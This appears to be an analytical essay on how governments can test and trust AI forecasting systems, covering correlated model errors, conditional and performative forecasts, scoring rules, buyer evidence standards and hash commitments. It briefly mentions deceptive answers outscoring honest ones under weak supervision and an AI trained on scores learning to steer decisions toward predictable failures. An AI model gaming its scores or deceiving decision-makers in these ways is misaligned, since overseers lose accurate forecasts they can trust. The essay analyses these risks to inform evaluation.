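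In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored each model by how much its answer helped another, often much smaller, model predict what a third model would say. The scores tracked accuracy fairly well in science and mathematics, with a correlation of 0.66 across subjects. The correlation was 0.33 in other subjects and almost zero in the humanities. In one experiment with four models, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least two of the models were told to deceive. The study used exam questions rather than forecasts, but political forecasting probably has more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

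### Early indicators

Unlike these methods, early indicators provide new information about the world. An early indicator is a short-term question whose answer should change a long-range forecast, and its value depends on how much the answer is likely to change that forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives two countries a 10% chance of going to war by 2040. The indicator is whether one of them will double its ammunition orders by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if war is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance is therefore 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%. Bayes' rule gives the chance of war if the orders double:

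Revised forecast = (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ 0.24 = 25%

If the orders don't double, the chance of war falls to (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ 0.76, or about 5.3%.

The indicator's worth can be measured by how much knowing the answer should improve the Brier score of the long forecast:

Worth = average of (revised forecast − original forecast)²

Weighting each possible answer by its probability gives an average of 0.24 × 0.15² + 0.76 × 0.047², or about 0.007. The expected Brier score without the indicator is 0.09, so the indicator should improve it by about 8%.

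Here is how that compares with a more dramatic indicator, full mobilisation by the end of 2027.

| Indicator | Chance if war is coming | Chance if it isn't | Forecast of war after "yes" | Forecast of war after "no" | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition orders double | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% | 0.0071 |
| Full mobilisation | 5% | 0.1% | 85% | 9.6% | 0.0033 |

Mobilisation would be far more alarming, but it is less than half as useful as an indicator, because it will almost certainly not happen and we would learn very little from its absence.

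Indicators can also help to compare forecasters. Suppose a rival gives war a 40% chance but agrees with the first forecaster about how likely the orders are to double if war is coming and if it is not. The rival should then give the indicator a 36% chance, compared with the first forecaster's 24%. If the orders double, the evidence favours the rival by 36 to 24, or 1.5 to 1. That is a small advantage, so it would take many fairly independent indicators to separate the two.

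It also helps to have forecasters write down in advance how each answer would change their forecast. A forecaster who said they would move from 10% to 25% if the orders doubled, but stays at 10% when they do, has to explain why.

The link between the indicator and the war is the weak point. The 60% and 20% are themselves judgements, and nobody can check them without many comparable cases. A system could forecast ammunition orders very accurately and still be wrong about what they imply. In the existential-risk tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

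In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring to find good indicators. Forecasters would be rewarded for predicting how informative other skilled forecasters will consider a question. This may well filter out irrelevant questions, but any mistake the forecasters share about what causes wars would also affect which indicators are chosen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the gains might be modest and extend only one to five years ahead.

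### When AI systems make the same mistake

Agreement among several AI systems, as among people, adds little support for a forecast if they all rely on the same evidence or tend to make the same mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 Metaculus questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, but Spiro overstates this result by describing the models as "a single oracle with noise". The study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. By this measure, a forecaster who always says 30% and one who always says 60% have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcome varies. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared mistake.

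A study from the forecasting company Mantic avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts directly. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used 113 Metaculus questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities. Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more from the others. This matters because the gain from averaging depends on how much the forecasts differ:

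Squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

The researchers tried every permitted way of dividing a team's five forecasts among the models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower than the best team overall, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions.

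Shared errors have weakened pooled forecasts before. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the statistical models that forecast COVID-19 cases for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Combining the models improved on the baseline by 34%, but would have improved on it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of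 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but picking out a correct model each time would have required already knowing the answer.

Adding people to the pool may not remove the shared errors either, because language models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd was biased on much the same subjects as the three models, although the comparison covers only five subject areas. Human forecasters can also share errors that don't come from AI. In the existential-risk tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed, so anyone who checked their agreement in 2022 would have been falsely reassured.

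## Can a forecast of what a policy would do be verified?

A government choosing between sanctions and negotiation needs to know where each would lead, but it will see the results of only the one it chooses. Waiting makes it possible to score a long-range forecast, such as one for 2040, but never a forecast of what the rejected policy would have done.

A forecast of what a policy would do is conditional, and Metaculus asks for conditional forecasts in pairs. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave Google's parent company a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if the rival search engine Bing won 5% of the market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true. Prediction markets refund conditional bets if the condition isn't met.

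Suppose an adviser says that war has a 30% chance if the government imposes sanctions and a 60% chance if it negotiates. The government imposes sanctions, so only the 30% forecast gets a score. The adviser's record would be the same if they had said 20% or 90% for negotiation, even though the case for sanctions depended on comparing the two forecasts.

Unlikely conditions also leave very few forecasts to score. Detecting a gap of 0.02 between two forecasters' Brier scores can take about 440 questions. If each question depends on a condition with a 5% chance of coming true, it would take about 8,800 questions.

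### Correct forecasts, wrong conclusions

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker about causes. Alexander's example is whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. It may well be, because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and could easily last into 2027.

Here is a version with numbers. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and 20% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad the following year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy after the election are:

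If the opposition wins: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

If the government wins: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

An opposition victory appears to double the risk, though in this example the result has no effect on the economy. Even if the opposition's policies cut the risk by 10 percentage points, its victory would still appear to raise the risk, because the forecasts would be 50% if it wins and 30% if it loses.

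In 2004, share prices rose and fell with George W. Bush's chances of re-election on a prediction market. Several commentators concluded that his victory would raise US share prices by about 20%. In *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) point out that bad economic news was hurting both share prices and Bush's chances. When a disappointing jobs report came out three weeks before the vote, Bush's chances immediately fell by 1.5 percentage points and share prices by about 0.5%.

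Election night gave a much cleaner comparison, because the news was about votes rather than the economy. When exit polls leaked, Bush's chances fell by about 25 percentage points and shares fell by 1%. When the real results came in, his chances rose by about 60 points and shares rose by 1.5%. Scaling each movement up to a 100-point change implies that a Bush victory would raise share prices by 4% or 2.5%, far less than the 20%.

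A decision can also reveal something about the people who make it. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the blogger dynomight, discusses a market that gave an 18% chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. The zone itself could raise the risk by leading NATO and Russian planes to clash. But declaring it would also suggest that NATO's leaders were willing to take other risks. The leaders already know how willing they are, so they can't attribute the whole gap to the zone.

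One remedy is to compare the options under the same background conditions. In the election example, a forecaster who considers only bad economies gets 70% whoever wins, which correctly shows that the winner has no effect. Alexander suggests that AI could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The forecaster has to include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and leave out anything the decision changes. If they miss a factor, the error won't show up in their score, because each conditional forecast can still be perfectly accurate.

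Basing the decision on the forecasts doesn't necessarily help. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar for heads, but the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. A trader should pay more for coin B, even though it is less likely to land heads, because if it turns out to be the tails coin, other traders may discover this and push its price below coin A's, in which case the trader gets a refund.

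The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets of this kind in 1999, accepts that such prices are biased, but argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when new information can emerge after traders set the price and before the decision. The organiser can avoid it by letting insiders trade and by announcing the decision time just beforehand. That may be feasible for a company, but it is much harder for a cabinet considering war, because it has secrets it can't share with forecasters and receives new intelligence until the last minute.

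### Replaying a game with one thing changed

FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell AI conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* says its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent, but consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition meant. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. The Institute expected to have a better measure within a few months.

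For questions about causes, the Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing, and play both copies forward to see what happens with and without the change, which a government can't do with a real policy.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) published the first results in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked what would happen if one civilisation became a republic, or received 500 extra gold. All nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts for the altered game when they knew about the change, though the gains were small.

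A separate check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. When the condition was the change to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition, but it was evidently responding in the wrong way.

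Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with eleven language models and 475 Freeciv worlds. They made eleven kinds of change, such as adding money or altering one civilisation's attitude to another, and compared each with a placebo, a change that should make almost no difference. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. To judge the predicted sizes, the researchers used this score:

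Score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

If a change adds 10 units to a quantity and the model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is −0.5. Predicting no effect scores 0. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for the worst. They mostly shifted their forecasts too far, and shifted them about as much for placebos as for real changes. A model like this would often be right that a policy would help, but a minister would do better to assume the policy had no effect than to believe the model's estimate of the benefit.

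OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 unaided, but a version with a manual on the game and extra tools scored +0.13, so the task was possible. But nobody has a comparable manual for international politics.

The researchers also had four models advise an AI player. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved its plans the most, while Kimi K3, the best of the four at ordinary forecasts, seemed to make them slightly worse. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but a buyer can't assume that the most accurate forecaster gives the best advice.

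It is unclear how far any of this applies outside the game Freeciv. Models with better overall scores in Li and colleagues' test tended to do better on real forecasting leaderboards, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95. But each comparison included only four to six models, and the overall score mixes ordinary forecasts with predictions about causes. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, so they can't study an opponent's adviser and adapt to it.

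### Letting chance decide

A government can't replay history, but it can sometimes choose between policies at random, as medical researchers do when they assign patients to treatments. The economy and the boldness of leaders don't influence a coin flip, so differences in outcomes afterward are due to the policy or to luck.

Random choice also removes a reason to lie. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), one option has a 50% chance of success, another has 25%, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. A forecaster who reports both honestly can expect a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better option is hopeless and honestly gives the other a 25% chance, the decision-maker picks the worse option, and the forecaster can expect a lower, and therefore better,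 score of 0.1875. An AI system trained on such scores could learn to steer decisions toward predictable failures. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that scores can guarantee honest forecasts for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

The decision-maker needs to randomize only some decisions. In dynomight's scheme, they roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, they choose the option they prefer and don't score the forecasts. If it lands on 20, they flip a coin to choose between two options and score the forecasts for the chosen one. They therefore take the option they think is worse in one decision out of 40, on average. If that option is worse by $40 million, the scheme costs an average of $1 million per decision.

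In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less harmful version for organisations that vote on proposals, in which they randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise adopt. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. The random rejections give reliable evidence about what happens without the changes, though forecasts of what happens with them could still be biased.

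The scorer also has to give more weight to options that were unlikely to be picked. If an option had a 5% chance, its score is multiplied by 20, so a single squared error of 0.64 counts as 12.8 and can outweigh all the other scores. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes avoiding random choice by scoring forecasters on how well they predict a proxy, such as the decision-maker's own private evidence about each option. The decision-maker can then always take the best option, but a poor proxy makes the scores less informative.

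Choosing at random is most practical for small, frequent decisions between options that all seem acceptable. An army could use it to compare a new schedule for its supply convoys with the current one. If a forecaster correctly predicts that the new schedule would cut the chance of an ambush from 30% to 20%, the army would need about 290 convoys on each schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Governments decide whether to defend an ally far too rarely for such a test, and they should not make that decision at random. A good record on convoys would be only indirect evidence about a forecaster's advice on war.

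### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can alter the probability it describes. If a forecast makes a candidate look certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home. In a simple model of this from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the more extreme the forecast, the closer the race becomes:

New chance = w × 50% + (1 − w) × original chance, where w = 4 × (forecast − 0.5)²

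Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning, but publishing that forecast would lower the chance to about 69%, making the forecast wrong. Publishing "73%" would lower the chance to about 73%, so that forecast would be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point. They show that a scoring rule can reward forecasts very close to a fixed point on yes-or-no questions if the forecast's influence is limited, but that this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes.

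Sometimes a public forecast changes the outcome so that no forecast can be correct. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance if a government does nothing and a 5% chance if it reinforces the border, which it will do if the forecast is 30% or more. Any forecast of at least 30% makes the true chance 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%, so no forecast can match the true chance. A forecaster who says 60% lowers the chance of an attack to 5% but has a poor expected Brier score of 0.35 (lower is better). The best expected score, 0.11, comes from saying exactly 30%, the lowest forecast that makes the government reinforce the border.

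The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving both figures, 60% without reinforcements and 5% with them, much as Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts for clients could depend on what the client did. Both figures can be correct, but if the government always reinforces the border, only the 5% is ever scored. An adviser who makes up the 60% figure every month will then have an excellent record, and the government will pay for reinforcements it may never have needed.

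Adversaries create a harder problem because they react on purpose. A rival state that knows which commercial system a government uses can buy access to it, describe several ways of preparing an attack, and choose the one that gets the lowest probability. A system that would have given warning of nine out of ten past attacks might therefore miss the next one. The rival could also plant false stories for the system to find or, if the system relies on market prices, trade to move those prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that when people base decisions on a price, traders may have reasons outside the market to manipulate it.

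An ordinary forecasting contest can't measure this weakness, because nobody in it is trying to surprise the forecaster. A better test would give specialists the access a rival would have and ask them to plan attacks that the system would rate as unlikely. The government could also make the weakness harder to exploit by keeping its choice of system, its private data and its threshold for action secret, though this would make outside checks more difficult.

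### Accuracy and the cost of mistakes

Even where forecasts don't affect the outcome, the forecaster with the best average score may not be the most useful. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and always prevents an attack that would otherwise cost 100. A government should act whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%, because the expected loss is then greater than the cost:

Threshold = cost of precaution ÷ loss prevented = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

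An error that moves a forecast from 15% to 5% adds as much to the expected Brier score as one that moves it from 85% to 95%, but only the first changes the decision. The table shows two forecasters, each making one of these errors, over 300 cases. The third-to-last column gives the number of attacks that would occur without precautions.

| Situation | Cases | Attacks without precautions | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
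|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Tense | 100 | 15 | 5% | 15% |
| Critical | 100 | 85 | 85% | 95% |

Scored against what would happen without precautions, both have a Brier score of about 0.095. The losses of a government that follows them are different:

| Situation | Loss when following A | Loss when following B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 200 (no action) | 200 (no action) |
| Tense | 1,500 (no action) | 1,000 (action) |
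| Critical | 1,000 (action) | 1,000 (action) |
| Total | 2,700 | 2,200 |

Taking precautions every time would cost 3,000, so B saves the government 800 and A saves 300. If B had said 99% in the critical cases, B's Brier score would have been 0.098, which is worse than A's, but B would still have been the better adviser.

The ranking depends on the cost of acting. If the precaution cost 90 instead of 10, the threshold would be 90%, and B's exaggeration in the critical cases would become the more expensive mistake. Following B would cost 10,700 and following A 10,200. The Brier score in effect gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%, but a government facing a particular decision has only one threshold and can calculate the losses there from the same forecasts and outcomes.

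The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of AI systems. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studied quantities with accelerating growth that may suddenly change course, such as epidemic cases and prices during hyperinflation. More capable language models made worse forecasts of the full range of outcomes because they put the top of the range too high. Scores based on a single conventional cutoff missed this error and ranked those models ahead. A health ministry that used those scores to choose a model could pay for far too many hospital beds.

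The calculation also needs a forecast of what the precaution will do. If it prevents only half the attacks, the government should act only when the probability of an attack is above 20%, because 10 ÷ (100 × 0.5) is 20%. Acting in the 100 tense cases would cost about 1,750 (1,000 for the precautions and about 750 for the attacks that still got through), compared with 1,500 for doing nothing. A government that trusted B's perfectly accurate 15%, but wrongly believed that the precaution always worked, would act and end up about 250 worse off than if it had done nothing.

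## What evidence should a decision-maker require?

Most ministries first see an AI forecaster in a sales presentation, and a vendor can nearly always find some measure on which its system did well. A buyer should therefore decide what evidence to require before seeing any results.

### Eight standards

1. Name the human opponent, and give both sides the same questions, information and time. The famous 34.7% lead over US intelligence analysts came from a comparison in which only one side had a good way of pooling its forecasts. If the AI system is a pool of several agents, it should face a pool of people.

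2. Let the user or a neutral party choose the questions, because clients and traders pick the ones that suit the method. The vendor should have to answer everything on the list.

3. Fix the settlement criteria and the judges before the first forecast. Lichtman's perfect record through 2020 needed one rule for 2000 and another for 2016.

4. Record the date of every forecast and disclose them all, because a consultant who is right 60% of the time can appear to be right 92% of the time if disappointed clients keep quiet. The buyer needs the individual forecasts as well as the average. If one forecaster is always one percentage point closer to the truth, comparing the two question by question will reveal it, but Alur and colleagues point out that two separate averages, each with its own margin of error, will probably hide it.

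5. Measure skill against the best cheap baseline. The Political Instability Task Force's model, known for "over 80% accuracy", was right less often than a forecast of stability everywhere. Some baselines are too easy. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, lists a forecaster who picks probabilities at random and scores about 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a harder one. It compares models on 3,000 Polymarket questions with the base rate for each group of questions.

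6. Set the sample size and the equivalence margin in advance. The small gap that Wilson reported between bots and professionals in summer 2026 was also compatible with a lead of about six points for either side. According to *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, even 100 unrelated questions will reveal a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

7. Match the subject and the horizon to the decision, because people's short-run accuracy in the existential-risk tournament had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. Subject labels can mislead too. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,353 concerned security and defence. All but 133 of those were template questions from a single database of conflict events.

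8. Disclose who benefits, since companies that sell AI forecasts and companies that sell human ones both publish comparisons of the two. It takes only a few words: de Neufville mentions working with Preseen in the same sentence that reports the company's success. Vendors should disclose, too, whether people edited the AI's forecasts.

A buyer should also ask for separate scores by subject and horizon. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which half the questions are evenly balanced and half concern events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% to every balanced question, for an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but scores 0.15 on the balanced questions, where answering 50% would score 0.25. The second forecaster has the better average, about 0.10, but a government worried about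 coups should hire the first.

### Committing to a secret forecast

Forecasters sometimes have good reasons to keep a forecast secret until the outcome is known, such as when publishing it would alert an adversary. A cryptographic hash lets others check afterwards that nobody has altered the forecast. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government standard, calls its hash functions secure because nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find two files with the same string.

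The procedure has three steps:

1. The vendor writes the question, the settlement criteria and the probability in a file, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. The vendor computes the file's hash with a function such as SHA-256, which gives 64 characters, and publishes it with a date somewhere the vendor can't change it later, such as a newspaper.
3. After the outcome is known, the vendor hands over the file. An auditor computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

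The random characters are there because forecasts are easy to guess. Without them, if a rival knows the wording and the probability is a whole percentage, there are only 101 possible files. The rival could hash them all in under a second and see which one matches.

The choice of hash function matters as well. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) showed that someone who can find different files with the same hash can publish the hash first and fit a text to it later. *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2007) demonstrated the trick with MD5, an older function. Stevens and colleagues announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the winner, and published a hash as proof. They had prepared twelve documents with that hash, each naming a different winner. They explained this on the same web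 page, to persuade people to stop using MD5.

Even a secure hash doesn't stop a vendor from committing to several forecasts and revealing only the best. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a vendor could publish a hash of each and later reveal only the correct one. The buyer can prevent this by requiring one numbered list that shows each question with a single hash beside it. If the vendor refuses to reveal forecast 17, everyone can see that it is missing. *Sealed predictions* describes a service that shows the hash and the premise of each prediction immediately and reveals the text on a date fixed in advance.

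A hash can't show who made the forecast. A vendor could seal the work of a human superforecaster and present it as the AI's.

### How much reliance does each kind of evidence support?

| Evidence | What it is | Reasonable reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Praise from clients, or a success rate or profit that the vendor reports | Enough to justify a trial |
| Backtest | Scores on past events | Enough to choose between versions and to justify a live test |
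| Live short-horizon test | Scores on new questions that settle within months | One opinion among several, on similar questions |
| Live test on matched questions | The same, with the buyer's subjects, horizons and information | As much weight as the human group it equalled, on those questions |
| Tested decision value | Evidence that people decide better with the forecasts than without them | Routine use for that kind of decision, with continued scoring |

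In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* noted that most claims of AI matching the best human forecasters relied on backtest results that nobody had reliably reproduced in large live tests.

These levels assume that each test was done well. A live test with twenty questions can be weaker evidence than a careful backtest with a thousand. The evidence also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. When the vendor replaces the underlying model, the buyer should run the old and new versions side by side on the same live questions before giving the new one the same weight.

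A government can test whether AI forecasts improve its decisions by choosing at random which officials see them, without making the decisions themselves at random. Suppose a consular service reviews 400 travel warnings a year. It could show the AI's forecasts to the officials handling a random half of them, and later compare the harm from needless warnings and missed dangers in each half. The service would have to keep the officials in the other half from getting the forecasts from colleagues.

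No forecast for 2040 can pass a matched live test in time to be useful. A navy planning its submarines can still read the AI's reasoning, check whether its forecasts are consistent with each other, and score its forecasts of early indicators. But the navy should treat the 2040 probability as an argument to examine, and prefer plans that would still work if the probability were badly wrong.

### Auditing a record of 46 out of 50

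Suppose a vendor says its AI predicted whether each of 50 governments would fall within six months, and was right 46 times, or 92% of the time. Four of the governments fell, so anyone who predicted that none would fall was also right 46 times.

The figure doesn't even reveal whether the AI predicted any of the four. It made four mistakes in total, so for every fall it caught, it must also have raised one false alarm. There are five possibilities:

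| Falls caught | False alarms | Chance of catching at least as many by flagging the same number at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Certain |
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.03% |

The buyer should first ask for the probabilities, because even a system in the top row may be skilful. If the vendor counted every forecast below 50% as "won't fall", all three of these systems would have been right 46 times:

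| Forecasts | Brier score | Skill relative to always saying 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for the four that fell, 5% for the others | 0.031 | 0.58 |
| 8% for every government | 0.074 | 0 |
| 45% for every government | 0.211 | −1.86 |

The first system never gave any government more than a 50% chance of falling, but it ranked the four that did fall highest. A foreign ministry would find that ranking very useful. If it relied on the third system's forecasts instead, it would prepare for every government to collapse.

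A harder baseline could reduce the first system's lead. Suppose that in earlier years minority governments fell within six months 30% of the time and other governments 2.5% of the time. Ten of the 50 were minority governments, including three of the four that fell. Forecasting from those two rates alone would score about 0.062, and against that baseline the system's skill is 0.49 instead of 0.58. That is still impressive, but more than 90% of the system's lead over the 8% forecast comes from the four governments that fell. If one regional crisis brought down three of them, the record contains only about two independent successes. If 8% of governments continue to fall, the buyer would need about 250 forecasts to see 20 fall.

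Here is what to ask for next:

| Request | Answer that weakens the claim | Answer that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| The dates of the forecasts | The AI made many of them days before a confidence vote | It made them all at the start, and the vendor published the hashes then |
| All similar forecasts by the vendor | The 50 are a selection from 400 | There are no others |
| How the 50 governments were chosen | The vendor picked them | The buyer picked them, or they cover a whole region |
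| The definition of "fall" and the name of the judge | The vendor's staff decided each case afterwards | Outside judges applied written rules without seeing the forecasts |
| Rival forecasts for the same 50 | The minority-government rule did as well | The AI beat that rule and a named panel with the same news |
| Any human changes to the forecasts | Analysts overruled the AI on the four that fell | Nobody changed anything |

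Without these answers, the decision-maker has only the claimant's word, which justifies a trial at most. Suppose the probabilities resemble the first system's and the other answers are all favourable. For a buyer who wants six-month forecasts of whether governments will fall, the record is then a small live test on matched questions. That would be a good reason to run the AI alongside the buyer's own analysts on the next 200 cases, but not to replace them. It would not be evidence that the AI can forecast wars or which governments will last five years.

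### ICD 203 and the proposed open contest

US intelligence agencies already have written standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, issued the current framework in 2015 and amended it in 2022. According to the government's *IC Analytic Standards* page, the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

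The directive adopts much of what Sherman Kent wanted. Analysts must express likelihood with fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55% to 80%. They should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and they should be clear enough about likelihood and timing for others to assess their accuracy. A range is still awkward to score, because if a "likely" event happens, the Brier score could be anything from 0.04 to about 0.20.

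The bigger gap is that the directive, as amended in 2022, doesn't require anyone to score forecasts against outcomes. Agencies must review their reports regularly, but against standards for sourcing, argument and the expression of uncertainty. In *The Limits of Prediction* (2019), the CIA analyst Bobby W. writes that agencies promote analysts for mastering accepted practices rather than for being right. Many agencies do review their reports for accuracy, but Bobby W. wants analysts to be required to check their own, with the results affecting their training and promotion. The National Intelligence University studied one of these practices, the use of labels such as "high confidence", and found that years of revised guidance had not shown that the labels give accurate insight into uncertainty.

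Reviewing the process is probably even less adequate for AI. A language model can easily produce a report that cites its sources, considers alternatives and argues clearly, even when its probabilities are poor.

Good Judgment has proposed a test that would score forecasts against outcomes. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch invited the leading AI companies to compete with superforecasters on the same questions, with the same start time, information and scoring rules. None had accepted when Hatch wrote. In its reply to the Forecasting Research Institute, Good Judgment outlined a contest that would also take its topics from decision-makers and cover a variety of time horizons.

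This would meet several of the eight standards, and a buyer would learn a lot from it. But the proposal specifies only "enough questions to matter", without a number or an equivalence margin. It also specifies neither a baseline, such as the market price, nor who would settle disputed questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, owns "Superforecaster" as a trademark and is building its own AI forecasting tools, so someone else should run the contest. The companies may be silent because they see little to gain, so their silence is not evidence that they expect to lose.

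### Cost, secrecy and delay

In a good test, people cost more than the AI. Astral Codex Ten reports a cost of $8 for one forecast, so 300 forecasts would cost $2,400. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes for its summer 2026 bot tournament, and professionals' time is an additional cost. A ministry can save much of this by testing the AI against its own analysts, which is also the comparison it most needs.

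How much to spend on testing a forecasting system depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a ministry sees a 30% chance that a system is worse than its analysts, and relying on a worse system would cost $2 million. A test that catches 80% of bad systems saves 0.3 × 0.8 × $2 million, or $480,000 on average. If the test also rejects 10% of good systems, and a good system is worth $1 million, those rejections cost 0.7 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $70,000 on average. The ministry should be willing to pay up to $410,000 for the test. If a bad system would cost an office only $20,000, the same test would save it less than $5,000, so a short trial would be enough.

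Secret forecasts can still be tested, even though the public can't check them. US intelligence analysts had a prediction market on their classified network. A government could run the AI on a similar network, have judges with security clearances from another agency decide how each question turned out, and give the results to a legislative committee. ODNI's directive already provides for reports to Congress on its reviews of intelligence products. Outsiders would still have to trust the judges, but the committee could use hashes to check that nobody had rewritten the forecasts.

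Governments seldom hold human advisers to these standards, though some people do meet them. Hatch says that candidates must forecast at least 100 questions on Good Judgment's public site before the company will consider certifying them as superforecasters. For everyone else, the fair solution is to score people and AI together. An AI that isn't excellent can still be worth using if it is better than the advice it would replace or can improve that advice.

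Bobby W. argues that scoring analysts is fair even though their warnings can change policy, because such cases are exceptions. That is probably right for routine reporting but less convincing for warnings of attack, which governments act on because the stakes are high.

The last objection is that waiting for proof wastes good advice. Superforecasters are slow and expensive, as Alexander points out, so without AI most questions would get no careful forecast. This is a strong argument for using AI forecasts now where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. An analyst who spends an extra hour on a country because the AI flagged it loses little if the AI is wrong. Meanwhile, the ministry can seal forecasts from both the AI and its own analysts on 25 questions a month. After a year it will have 300 pairs to score as the questions resolve.

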